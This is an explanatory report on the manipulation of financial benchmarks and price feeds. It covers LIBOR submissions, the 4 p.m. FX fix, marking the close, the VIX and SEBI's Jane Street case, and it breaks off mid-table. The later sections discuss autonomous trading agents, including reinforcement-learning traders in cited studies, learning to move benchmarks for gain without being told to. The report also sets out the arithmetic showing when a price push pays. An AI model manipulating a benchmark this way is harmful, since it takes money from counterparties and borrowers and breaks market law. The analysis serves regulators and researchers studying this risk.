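# Autonomous agents and the integrity of financial benchmarks, reference rates and price feeds

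## What benchmarks and price feeds are, and why anyone would move one

A financial benchmark is a published number, calculated by a stated method, that contracts and funds use as a reference. Benchmarks determine the interest on many loans, the value of index funds and the payout on many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Trades by autonomous agents (software that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one) can enter a benchmark's calculation, and many of these agents also act on the result.

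A buyer and a seller might agree on a price of $60 a barrel for 100,000 barrels of oil, to be settled in cash three months later without any oil being delivered. If the benchmark on that day is above $60, the seller pays the buyer the difference on every barrel; if it is below, the buyer pays the seller. If supply and demand would have put the benchmark at exactly $60.00, neither side should owe anything. But if the published figure is $60.25, an error of less than half a percent, the seller owes $25,000 and has to pay it whether the cause was a typing mistake, nervous trading or deliberate manipulation.

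The buyer's contract is a linked position, meaning a holding whose value depends on the benchmark. Floating-rate loans are linked positions too, and much smaller errors matter for them. If the benchmark is one hundredth of a percentage point too high, the borrower on a $1 billion loan overpays the lender by $100,000 a year. A distortion is any departure of a benchmark from what it is meant to measure. Manipulation is distortion that someone causes for gain, and most laws also require intent or a similar mental state.

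### How the number is made

The usual definition of a benchmark comes from *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), published by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators. The definition covers any price, estimate, rate, index or value that is available to users, calculated periodically by a formula or an assessment, and used to fix a payment, price a financial instrument or measure performance. It excludes the prices of single securities, but a trader has the same reason to move a closing share price as an index when either one settles an option.

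Some administrators calculate a benchmark by asking banks to submit rates. For the Japanese yen TIBOR, the Tokyo interbank rate, a panel of banks submits rates for lending between prime banks. The administrator discards the two highest and the two lowest and averages the rest. This method is vulnerable because the banks on a panel may hold positions that gain from a higher or lower result. IOSCO says the risk grows when banks can decide whether to submit and which data to use. The rigging of LIBOR, the London counterpart, prompted IOSCO's 2013 principles.

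Other administrators work from completed trades. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) each business day from overnight loans backed by US Treasury securities. It ranks the loans by interest rate and takes the rate at the midpoint of the total amount lent. Australia made a similar change to its bank bill swap rate, a short-term interest rate, in 2013. Banking Day's *IOSCO finalises benchmark principles* reported that the rate's administrator had stopped collecting submissions and took rates from the market instead. A bank that trades in that market can still hold a position linked to the rate, so the article overstates the change when it says the administrator no longer had to deal with submitters' conflicts of interest. The bank now has to trade to move the rate, and the arithmetic further on shows how much that costs.

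A benchmark can also rest on quotes, the prices at which traders offer to deal. The VIX measures how much the options market expects the S&P 500 share index to move over the next 30 days. The exchange group Cboe calculates it from bid and ask quotes for options on the index. IOSCO accepts quotes for such volatility indices because they come from a working options market, and adds that a firm bid or offer is sometimes more meaningful than an outlying trade. The drawback is that a trader who posts a quote pays nothing unless someone accepts it.

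ICE Benchmark Administration sets the LBMA Gold Price by auction twice each London business day. Participants enter how much they would buy or sell at a starting price, and the system changes the price round by round until the buy and sell volumes nearly balance.

An index combines many prices. For the S&P 500, S&P Dow Jones Indices multiplies each company's share price by the number of shares open to public trading, adds up the results and divides by a scaling number. A trader who pushes up one company's share price therefore moves the index only in proportion to that company's weight. A 5% jump in a company with a 1% weight lifts the index by 0.05%. Pass-through is the fraction of a market price move that reaches the benchmark.

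The newest method is the price feed, a stream of prices delivered directly to software that acts on it. An oracle supplies such a feed to programs running on a blockchain, because those programs cannot fetch outside data themselves. In the price feeds of Chainlink, a large oracle network, independent operators each collect prices from data providers, and a program on the blockchain records the median of their reports. Lending programs read the feed and sell a borrower's collateral once its value falls too low. Nobody checks the price before the sale, and attackers have exploited this many times.

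The administrator controls how a benchmark is made and is responsible for every stage, even if it hires another firm to do the calculation. The World Markets Company was the administrator IOSCO (2014) examined when it reviewed the WM/Reuters 4 p.m. London closing spot rate, an exchange-rate benchmark. Contributors supply data, and users own the contracts or funds that refer to the result. IOSCO calls contributors "submitters", but its definition of a submission excludes data from regulated exchanges that must publish their trades. An agent trading on such an exchange can therefore contribute to a benchmark without being covered by the code of conduct that IOSCO wants for submitters.

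In a later statement, carried by Mondo Visione, IOSCO encouraged users to choose a benchmark that fits their needs and warned that the benchmarks with the most liquid hedging instruments may not match the risk a user wants to manage. Once a contract names a benchmark, though, the user usually has to keep it until the contract ends.

When a benchmark is calculated from trades, the administrator normally averages their prices over a calculation window, the period whose trades, quotes or submissions count. Two common averages are the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which counts each trade in proportion to its size, and the time-weighted average price (TWAP), which counts each moment of the window equally. Suppose that in a two-minute window 900 units trade at $100 during the first minute and 100 units trade at $102 during the second. The VWAP is $100.20 and the TWAP is $101. A TWAP is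 easier to move for a trader who can hold the price up for a long time with little volume, while a VWAP is easier to move for one who can put through a very large trade in a few seconds.

### Three kinds of trading agent

A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. Given an order to buy 30,000 shares in half an hour, it might buy 1,000 a minute and pause whenever the price rises by more than 1%. Anyone with the code and the market data can work out what it will do next.

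The designer of a reinforcement-learning trader doesn't write such a rule, but instead chooses what the program observes (recent prices, the waiting orders, its own holdings), what it can do (buy, sell or wait, and how much) and a reward, usually profit or low trading cost. The program then tries actions, often in a simulated market, and training shifts it towards the ones that earned more reward. No person specified the finished strategy, and its designers learn much of what it does by testing it.

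A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to pursue a goal stated in ordinary words. The model takes in the goal along with news and market data, plans a series of steps and uses tools to carry them out. IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), drawing on the Bank for International Settlements, describes such systems as having planning abilities, typically long-term memory and access to tools, which may include the ability to "perform market trades".

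Fixed-rule programs are still central to live trading. The trade publisher A-Team Insight describes trading systems in layers. Fast, predictable engines execute orders and make markets (stand ready to buy and sell). Learning systems, including those that use reinforcement learning, adjust the engines' settings, timing and choice of venue within set limits. In the top layer, language-model agents flag risks and help traders set up and supervise strategies, while people keep control of the actions. This is one publisher's account, and there is little public evidence of how much live trading reinforcement learning handles, since firms have little reason to publish it.

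Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of the field by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. Of the firms that responded, 80% had deployed AI agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which followed a Financial Times report. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. The survey answers were self-reported, and only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, so the 2% may be two firms. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) also found wide adoption with limited autonomy in the survey. Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital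 Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) reported the same pattern, with nearly half of the firms in a survey using generative AI in production.

Traders think fully agentic trading is still far off. Those interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) pointed to the risk of an agent going rogue and to the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in that answer, but an industry group in WatersTechnology's *Adoption with caution* agreed that fully autonomous behaviour was "nowhere near production-ready", citing risk and governance. Some of the people who decide on staffing are less sure that traders' jobs are safe. A markets executive in Risk.net's *AI could shrink trader roles* raised the idea of replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. The article named hedging and bond markets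 among the areas where buyers of the technology see an opportunity.

These figures also make the line between assistant and trader look firmer than it is. Large US banks have begun to give agents jobs in trading and treasury departments, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026). *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026) reports that banks also use language models such as Claude to build bots that answer clients' requests for currency quotes. Such a bot may run on fixed rules that a language model helped to write, without using a language model while it trades. And surveys of regulated firms miss private individuals and much of the crypto market, where software can trade from a blockchain wallet with no supervised firm behind it.

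### What a push costs and what it earns

Any of these agents moves prices when it trades. A buyer takes the cheapest offers first and pays more for the next ones, and other traders who notice the buying raise their prices. This effect of a trader's own orders on the market price is called price impact. It is normally a nuisance because it makes large purchases expensive, but it can be worth paying for if the trader has a linked position.

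Suppose the benchmark in the oil contract example is the average price over a half-hour window. The buyer holds N linked units, here 100,000 barrels, and buys Q barrels in the market at an even pace during the window. Each barrel bought raises the price by L dollars. Without these purchases, the price would have stayed flat. Other people's trading is spread evenly across the window, so VWAP and TWAP are the same.

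The first barrel costs almost nothing extra and the last costs LQ extra, so the average price paid rises by LQ/2. The benchmark averages the same steadily climbing price, so it rises by LQ/2 as well. After the window the price falls back, and the barrels are again worth their fair value. The linked position has gained N × LQ/2, and the purchase has lost Q × LQ/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

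net gain = (L/2) × Q × (N − Q).

This is zero when the trader buys either nothing or as many barrels as the linked position covers, and greatest halfway between, at Q = N/2, where it equals LN²/8.

Let L be $0.00001, so buying 1,000 barrels raises the price by one cent. The table shows the result for purchases of different sizes.

| Barrels bought in the window | Rise in benchmark | Gain on linked position | Cost of the purchase | Net gain |
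|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.05 | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| 25,000 | $0.125 | $12,500 | $3,125 | $9,375 |
| 50,000 | $0.25 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 75,000 | $0.375 | $37,500 | $28,125 | $9,375 |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

The most profitable purchase, 50,000 barrels, produces the $60.25 of the opening example. The gain grows in proportion to Q while the cost grows with its square, so a small push costs little relative to what it earns. In the first row, a cost of $500 brings in $5,000. In this model, anyone who holds a linked position, whatever its size, can profit from some push. A seller of the contract would profit in the same way by selling oil in the window.

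The largest possible net gain rises with the square of N, the size of the linked position. A trader with 200,000 linked barrels could make a net gain of $50,000. The physical oil market doesn't limit N, because two parties can write a cash-settled contract on more barrels than anyone could deliver.

For a given N, the gain also rises with L. A higher L makes each purchase more expensive, but it raises the benchmark by the same amount, and the trader holds more linked barrels than he or she buys. If L were ten times larger, the best purchase would still be 50,000 barrels and the net gain would be $125,000. Thin markets, where small orders move prices a long way, are therefore the most tempting to manipulate. In practice, though, a thin market may not have 50,000 barrels for sale in half an hour, and a jump of $2.50 is hard to overlook.

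In the consultation behind the 2013 principles, many respondents told IOSCO that indices built on transaction data minimised, or even eliminated, the risks of conflict and manipulation that reference rates carried. IOSCO agreed that visible trades in an active market build confidence and help surveillance, but accepted that having a market does not rule out manipulation. The arithmetic supports IOSCO. Unlike a bank making a false submission, the manipulator here has to spend $12,500 in the market, but still doubles the money.

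Real traders face costs that the model omits, the simplest of which is fees. At ten cents a barrel, the best purchase shrinks to 40,000 barrels and the net gain to $8,000. At fifty cents, no push pays. Selling the oil afterwards can cost more than fees, but the model assumes the trader gets fair value for it. If selling pushes the price down as much as buying pushed it up, and starts only after the price has fallen back, the best purchase is 25,000 barrels, for a net gain of $6,250. If only half of the price move reaches the benchmark, the best net gain falls to a quarter of the model's original figure, or $3,125. Other traders may also spot the artificial price and sell into it, which lowers L.

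A manipulator also risks a penalty. If the chance of being caught and fined is one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $1.25 million to outweigh an expected profit of $12,500. A human trader may also fear prison or losing their career. An autonomous agent takes a fine into account only if someone has put it into the agent's rules, reward or instructions, or if the agent has learned the law from its training data and gives it weight.

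## How people have moved benchmarks: false submissions and trading in the calculation window

Unlike the oil buyer in the earlier example, the banks that set LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, could move the benchmark without spending money in the market, by changing the numbers they submitted. LIBOR was published for several currencies and loan lengths, and at its height it was used to set the interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

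### LIBOR and the hypothetical question

Every working day the British Bankers' Association, the trade body that ran LIBOR until 2014, asked each panel bank what rate it could borrow at just before 11 a.m. if it sought offers from other banks for a loan of reasonable size and accepted one. A bank had to answer even if it had borrowed nothing for weeks, and often there was no loan to check the answer against. In his 2017 speech *The future of LIBOR*, Andrew Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gave the extreme example of one currency and loan length for which a panel of about a dozen banks had made just fifteen relevant transactions in all of 2016.

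LIBOR, like yen TIBOR, was a trimmed mean. For much of the period of the scandal, sixteen banks submitted rates for dollar LIBOR. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight.

Suppose the honest answers are 3.00%, 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.15%. The middle eight run from 3.04% to 3.11% and average 3.075%. If the bank at 3.00% submits 3.50% instead, the calculation drops its answer as one of the four highest, but LIBOR still rises. With one fewer honest answer at the bottom, 3.04% becomes one of the four lowest and is dropped, while 3.12% moves into the middle eight. The average rises by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) to 3.085%, and it would have risen by the same amount if the bank had submitted 30%.

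If the banks at 3.00%, 3.01% and 3.02% all do this together, the middle eight run from 3.07% to 3.14% and LIBOR rises by three basis points. The protection fails once five banks collude, because only the four highest answers are dropped and the fifth enters the average at its full value. The last column of the table shows what each case is worth to a trader who receives LIBOR on $10 billion for three months.

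| Banks submitting 3.50% | LIBOR | Rise in basis points | Gain on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.075% | 0 | $0 |
| One | 3.085% | 1 | $250,000 |
| Three | 3.105% | 3 | $750,000 |
| Five | 3.1675% | 9.25 | $2,312,500 |

Trimming does limit the effect of one extreme submission. In a plain average of all sixteen answers, the lone 3.50% would have raised the rate by about three basis points, and a higher number would have raised it further. But trimming doesn't stop a small lie. If the bank at 3.07% submits 3.09%, it stays among the middle eight and raises LIBOR by a quarter of a basis point. That is worth $62,500 on the same position, and nobody reading the sixteen answers would see anything odd.

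Banks made false submissions for two reasons. Their derivatives traders held positions that gained or lost with each day's rate, so they asked the colleagues who made the submissions to raise or lower them. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, counted at least 173 such requests about dollar LIBOR in its 2012 final notice to Barclays. Eleven of them passed on requests from traders at other banks. Banks also wanted to protect their reputations. The association published each bank's submission, and during the financial crisis a high one suggested that other banks no longer trusted the bank with their money. Managers at Barclays therefore told submitters to keep their submissions low.

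Barclays settled first, in June 2012, paying $200 million to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), $160 million to the US Department of Justice and £59.5 million to the FSA. UBS settled that December for about $1.5 billion. The FSA found at least 2,000 written requests at UBS, and at least 45 people who took part in the practice or knew about it. UBS traders had also paid outside brokers to help influence other banks' submissions. Deutsche Bank's settlement, in April 2015, was the largest, at about $2.5 billion.

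Courts later struggled to decide when a submission was false. If a bank could have borrowed anywhere between 3.06% and 3.09%, a submission of 3.09% chosen to please a trader is self-serving but may still be true. A US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders in 2022 because prosecutors hadn't proved that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader who had spent more than five years in prison, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays. The trial judges had told the juries that a submission influenced by trading interests could not, as a matter of law, be genuine. The Supreme Court held that the juries should have decided whether the submissions were genuine, though it also thought a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

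Most LIBOR rates ended in December 2021, and the last dollar panel stopped submitting in June 2023. Dollar contracts have mostly moved to SOFR and sterling contracts to SONIA, the Sterling Overnight Index Average, both based on completed overnight loans. False submissions are still possible for some benchmarks, such as yen TIBOR, which relies on a panel of banks.

### Trading at the 4 p.m. fix

Traders rigged the WM/Reuters 4 p.m. London rate, known as the fix, even though it was calculated from market data. Until February 2015, the calculation window for the main currencies lasted one minute, centred on 4 p.m. The administrator sampled trades and quotes each second and took the median. A single large trade would barely affect the median, so a trader who wanted to move the fix had to keep buying or selling throughout the minute.

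Banks had linked positions because of a service they sold to clients. A fund that wanted €200 million could ask its bank in the afternoon to supply the euros at whatever the fix turned out to be. The bank then had to buy them in the market, and it kept any difference between its average price and the fix. If it paid $1.3000 per euro on average and the fix came out at $1.3010, it made $200,000. It could make a profit more likely by buying some of the euros before the window and then buying heavily inside it, so that its last purchases raised the price at which it sold to the client.

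The plan could go wrong if another bank had large orders to sell euros in the same minute. Traders at competing banks therefore used private chat rooms, including one they called "The Cartel", to share the direction and size of their clients' orders. Traders whose orders ran the same way could pass them to one person, who would then have more effect on the price. A trader with opposing orders could match them with someone outside the group before 4 p.m. to keep them out of the window.

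In November 2014 the CFTC fined five banks a total of about $1.5 billion for attempting to manipulate foreign exchange fixes, and the FCA fined the same five £1.1 billion. The FCA's final notices describe individual days on which traders tried to move a fix. On one of those days HSBC made $162,000 selling sterling. That was small compared with the fines, but the fix was set every working day. In May 2015 four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the price of dollars and euros, with criminal fines of more than $2.5 billion. But in 2018 a New York jury acquitted three traders from the Cartel chat room, who had argued that they were sharing ordinary market information.

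Some of the movement at 4 p.m. happens without collusion. Index funds all rebalance at the end of the month and want the same rate, so banks legitimately hedging those orders trade in the same minute and move the price. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, recognised this in its 2014 report *Foreign Exchange Benchmarks* and recommended a wider window. WM's window for these currencies is now five minutes.

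### Closing prices and the VIX

A closing share price has the same weakness as the fix, and manipulating it is known as "marking the close". The clearest case involving automated trading is that of Athena Capital Research, a New York firm that the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined $1 million in 2014. When the closing auction on the Nasdaq exchange needed sellers, Athena would agree to sell shares at the auction price, which was not yet known, and buy the shares it needed beforehand. In the last two seconds of the trading day, its program sent a burst of buy orders, which raised the price Athena would receive in the auction. When the auction needed buyers, Athena did the reverse. By the commission's figures, Athena accounted for more than 70% of trading in the affected shares in those seconds. The program carried out the trades, but Athena's staff had designed the strategy and discussed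 it by email. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Options give traders a reason to move closing share prices on the days the options expire. Ni, Pearson and Poteshman (2005), in *Stock price clustering on option expiration dates*, found that closing prices of US shares bunched on those days around the strike prices, the levels at which the options begin to pay. They estimated that this shifted the day's return on an average share with options by at least 0.165 percentage points. They attributed the bunching partly to option dealers adjusting their hedges in good faith and partly to manipulation by firms trading for themselves.

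Cboe's VIX combines weaknesses of both kinds of market. VIX futures and options settle against a special value that Cboe calculates from S&P 500 option prices in one opening auction each month. The formula weights each option by the inverse square of its strike price, so options that pay only in a crash count heavily even though they cost very little and few people trade them. It also leaves out every option beyond two consecutive strikes with no bids, so a small bid for an almost worthless option can bring a run of further options into the calculation.

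Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P options jumped at settlement, but only in the options used in the VIX formula, and that it jumped more in options with more influence on the result. They concluded, partly by comparing the VIX with a similar volatility contract that settles differently, that manipulation fitted this pattern better than honest hedging. Hedging could explain some of it, because a trader whose VIX contract is about to expire may want the underlying options instead. The contracts that settled were also several times larger than the S&P trades that set their value. A VIX future pays $1,000 per index point, so an error of a tenth of a point on 100,000 contracts moves $10 million from one side to the other.

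Their evidence is a statistical screen of prices and volumes, which does not identify any trader. Saha, Malkiel and Rinaudo (2019), in *Has the VIX index been manipulated?*, modelled the index from ordinary market conditions and found no sign of manipulation. A suspicious trading pattern can leave the traders' purpose unclear, and the same problem arises in the largest recent case.

### The Jane Street case

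On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, barred four companies of Jane Street, a US firm that trades with its own money, from Indian markets. The order was interim, and SEBI made it without a hearing. It accused the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, and ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees in alleged unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) put that at $570 million and the firm's trading gains in India at $4.3 billion in a little over two years. (The dollar figures below use the same exchange rate.)

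In the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), SEBI's reasoning begins with the difference in size between the markets for Bank Nifty options and the shares in the index. On 17 January 2024, when Bank Nifty options expired, turnover in the 12 shares was 292 billion rupees ($3.4 billion). Turnover in the options, converted into the value of shares that would carry the same risk, was 353 times as large. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest shares in the index.

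This imbalance lets a trader build a very large linked position in the options without moving their prices much, then influence the index through the far smaller share market. It also means that most option traders judge an option by the index, without trading the shares or knowing who is moving them. The figure of 353 exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. Turnover counts an option again each time it changes hands, and many traders on an expiry day buy and sell within minutes, so the positions still open at the close are far smaller than the turnover.

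SEBI studied 17 January closely because it was Jane Street's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options. The index opened 3% down that day after poor results from HDFC Bank. According to SEBI, the firm then traded in two stages. In the morning it bought shares of banks in the index and futures on them (contracts to buy at a set price later). At the same time, it bought put options, which gain when the index falls, and sold call options, which gain when it rises. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures.

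| Period | Shares and futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 billion rupees | Added 321 billion rupees of exposure to a fall |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 53.7 billion rupees | Closed some positions and let others expire |
| Result for the day | Lost 0.6 billion rupees ($7 million) | Gained 7.3 billion rupees ($86 million) |

According to SEBI, the firm's morning purchases held the index up, which made calls expensive and puts cheap, and the firm sold calls and bought puts. SEBI says its afternoon sales then pushed the index down before the options expired. In most of the bank shares, the firm accounted for between 15% and 25% of all trading value during each stage. SEBI argues that nobody would trade shares in such size and reverse the position the same day, at a loss, without another purpose. As in the oil example, the trade was lopsided. The option exposure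 built that morning was 7.3 times the share and futures purchases, and the day's option profit was 12 times the loss on them. But the index was falling on bad news anyway, so an unknown part of the profit did not come from any effect the firm's trades had on the index.

SEBI alleges this pattern on 15 days, with profits of 39.1 billion rupees on options and losses of 2 billion rupees on shares and futures. It alleges "extended marking the close" on three other days. On 10 July 2024, for example, the firm traded little until 2:30 p.m., then sold heavily in the last hour while holding options that gained from a lower close. It made up more than a third of the trading value in HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank futures in that hour. Kansal (2025), in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, counts 18 Bank Nifty days across the two patterns between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI saw the closing pattern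 again on three days in May 2025, in the broader Nifty index. Informist reported that the next phase of the investigation would cover more expiry days and possibly more indices, including the Sensex.

To choose these days, SEBI ranked all trading days by the firm's profit in Bank Nifty options, took the top 30 and worked mainly from the expiry days among them. It says that profit is no sign of illegality and that its case rests on the trading patterns. Still, a strategy that lost money as often as it won would also look very profitable on its best days.

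#### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street denies manipulation and says the trades were conventional index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). If options imply a higher level for the index than the shares do, an index arbitrageur sells the index through options, buys the shares and waits for the two prices to meet. When the options expire, the arbitrageur no longer needs the shares and sells them. An outside observer would see the same sequence of trades that SEBI describes.

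The price data in the order make it possible to check whether such a gap existed. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike price amounts to agreeing to buy the index at that strike, so on expiry day

index level implied by options ≈ strike price + call price − put price.

At the end of the first minute of trading, the call with a strike of 47,000 cost 479.90 and the put 144.90. The options therefore implied an index level of 47,335. The index calculated from share prices was 46,814, which was 521 points lower. A minute later the gap was 300 points, and by the end of the eighth minute it was about 10.

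This is good evidence for the firm's account of the opening minutes. There was a real gap, and buying shares while selling the index through options was the normal way to profit from it. The evidence also weakens SEBI's claim that the purchases misled option traders at that point. The call fell from 479.90 to 308.05 over those minutes, although the index was rising.

The sizes of the trades are harder to explain as arbitrage, because an arbitrageur normally buys about as much as it sells. In those eight minutes Jane Street bought 5.7 billion rupees of the six largest shares and their futures, and used options to add 87.5 billion rupees of exposure to a fall in the index, over 15 times as much. Most of that exposure had no matching shares and was a bet on the index falling. It may have been a fair bet, given that the options were overpriced, but the price gap had nearly closed by 9:23 and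 the firm kept adding exposure until late morning. When SEBI first asked, in August 2024, the firm replied that the share trades served to "remove unwanted delta", where delta is how much an option's value changes when the index moves. SEBI dismissed this as a bland statement.

Some of SEBI's measurements are also weaker evidence than they seem. To show that Jane Street pushed prices up, SEBI took the price of each of the firm's trades, subtracted the price of the trade just before it, and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank shares that morning, the total was +1,653 rupees for Jane Street and −1,659 for everyone else, while the share itself cost about 990 rupees and fell by 6. Anyone who buys at the asking price just after someone else has sold at the lower bid price adds a little to such a total, even if the bid and asking prices don't change. The total shows that the firm traded impatiently,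 but it can't show how far the share would have fallen without the firm's trades.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), the firm's counsel told the tribunal hearing the appeal that index shares rose when Jane Street sold. This would be strong evidence against manipulation if it happened on most of the days in question. A single day would show little, because a trader's selling can slow a rise without stopping it.

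#### Earlier reviews and the appeal

SEBI began looking into Jane Street in April 2024, after press reports of a US lawsuit in which the firm accused a rival, Millennium, of using its secret strategy for Indian options. In July SEBI asked the National Stock Exchange to examine the firm's trades. The exchange reported in November 2024, and SEBI's Integrated Surveillance Department in December. Kochuveedan (2026) reports in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* that the firm's counsel told the tribunal that neither had found evidence of manipulation.

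The two reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 17 January 2024, the day at the centre of SEBI's case. The July 2025 order covers trading up to March 2025 and adds the days in May 2025. If counsel describes the reports correctly, SEBI's surveillance staff looked at a period that included the 17 January trades and did not find what SEBI alleged seven months later. The reports can't clear the firm of the closing-hour trades of July 2024 or May 2025, which came after the review period. It is also unclear what tests the reviewers applied, and the firm is seeking the surveillance department's report, among other documents.

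SEBI set up a new team in December 2024 after noticing unusual volatility on expiry days and a few traders with very large positions. By 4 February 2025 the team had seen apparent violations, and two days later the exchange warned Jane Street to avoid large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI treats the firm's big option positions in May as defiance of that warning. Business Standard's *Jane Street to SAT* (2026) reported that the firm's counsel replied that nobody had defined "large", although an internal SEBI report used a limit of 5 billion rupees. He said the firm had stopped trading for a few weeks and resumed when no clarification came.

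Jane Street deposited the 48.4 billion rupees and SEBI lifted the ban on 18 July 2025, but the firm had still not resumed trading in India in October 2026. Its appeal before the Securities Appellate Tribunal is for access to SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, the complaints SEBI received, and complete trade logs. SEBI's counsel said SEBI had supplied the logs with only the counterparties' names removed, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). He called the wider request a fishing exercise and argued that the firm should explain its trades, adding that SEBI would probably withdraw the order if the explanation was convincing.

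On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI says it is still investigating, so more than a year after the order there is no final finding on whether Jane Street manipulated anything.

SEBI has also brought smaller cases. It barred a JPMorgan unit in Mauritius over trades in the BSE exchange's closing auction, a session India introduced to set closing prices. It lifted the ban in September 2026 after the unit and an Indian broker deposited 29.6 million rupees, a tiny fraction of Jane Street's deposit, according to Business Today's *Index manipulation case* (2026). Business Standard's *India lifts ban on JPMorgan Chase & Co unit* (2026) reported that the investigation was continuing, and Business Today's *CAS case* (2026) reported that the unit was expected to argue that any breach was technical.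 That same month, SEBI accused two related Indian companies of distorting prices with alternating futures trades to profit on options. The companies had picked smaller, less liquid shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

### Which steps needed people

Rigging LIBOR required cooperation at almost every step. A derivatives trader couldn't enter the bank's rate, so he had to persuade the colleague who did to submit one that benefited him. Moving LIBOR by more than a basis point or so usually also required help from friends at other banks or a paid broker. Each request risked a refusal and left a message for investigators to find. A language-model agent could write such messages too, but a person or another agent would still have to agree.

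The currency traders needed chat rooms to learn about one another's orders because each could see only their own clients' orders. An agent that handled one large bank's orders could buy before the window and again inside it without consulting anyone, but it would risk meeting a bigger seller at 4 p.m., a risk the chat rooms had removed for the traders.

Marking a close takes even less cooperation. Athena's staff chose the strategy, and a program then carried it out day after day. In the Jane Street case, SEBI does not allege that the firm colluded with its trading partners. People did have to set up the accounts and capital first. For instance, foreign investors in India may not buy and sell shares within the same day, so the firm used an Indian subsidiary for those trades. Every remaining step that SEBI describes was an order on an exchange, which an autonomous agent can send.

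Such a scheme also doesn't require anyone to make a false statement. A LIBOR submitter answered a question, and a court could examine whether the answer was true. On 17 January 2024 Jane Street bought real shares and sold them again, and SEBI had to infer the firm's purpose from the size and timing of the trades and the loss the firm took on them. An agent that learned the same sequence by trial and error would leave the same trades, but no emails or chats to explain them.

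## How a trading agent learns to move a benchmark without being told to

Researchers have trained agents like this in simulated markets, where the researchers decide what the agent earns and can rerun a trading session thousands of times. The experiment closest to the oil example has two versions. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) uses a manipulator with a hand-written strategy. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) adds one that learns its strategy through reinforcement learning.

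### The simulated market

In the 2019 version, eleven traders deal in one security through an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A session lasts 10,000 time steps. The security's true value starts at 100,000, takes a random shock at every step and tends to drift back toward that level. Each trader arrives at about 50 random moments, each time cancelling any old order and placing a new one to buy or sell a single unit. No trader may own more than ten units or owe more than ten. The benchmark is the VWAP of all trades in the session, which is the average trade price because every trade is for one unit.

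Ten of the eleven traders are background traders with no stake in the benchmark. Each gets an imprecise reading of the security's true value and has its own reasons to want more or less of it. It demands a random profit of up to 1,000 on the trade, but accepts less if an offer already on the book is good enough. Economists call such traders "zero-intelligence" because they follow a simple, partly random rule and don't try to outthink other traders.

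The eleventh trader is the manipulator, which has a linked position of 40 units. It gains from a higher benchmark in some runs and from a lower one in others. The hand-written version behaves like a background trader, except that it shifts every price it offers, whether buying or selling, by a fixed amount. It shifts prices up in runs where it gains from a higher benchmark and down in the others.

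The researchers let the manipulator use an offset of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, and gave the background traders five settings of their own. They then looked for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no trader would earn more by changing only their own strategy, and ran at least 50,000 sessions for each combination they tested. They tested three markets, from a calm one where traders knew little about the true value to a volatile one where they knew it almost exactly. In all three, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator used an offset of 2,500, or 2.5% of the security's average value.

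The linked position makes these bad prices worthwhile. Suppose a session has 30 trades and the manipulator pays 300 more than it needed to in one of them. The average price rises by 10, which is worth 400 on 40 linked units. If there were 60 trades, the same purchase would bring in only 200, a loss of 100. A single overpriced trade therefore pays only if the linked position is larger than the number of units traded in the session. Zhang (2019), who studied contracts settled in cash against a benchmark, pointed out that positions in these contracts often far exceed the trades that set the benchmark, as they did with the VIX and the Bank Nifty.

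The table shows who gained and who lost when the manipulator moved the benchmark.

| Group | Result from trading | Result from the benchmark | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
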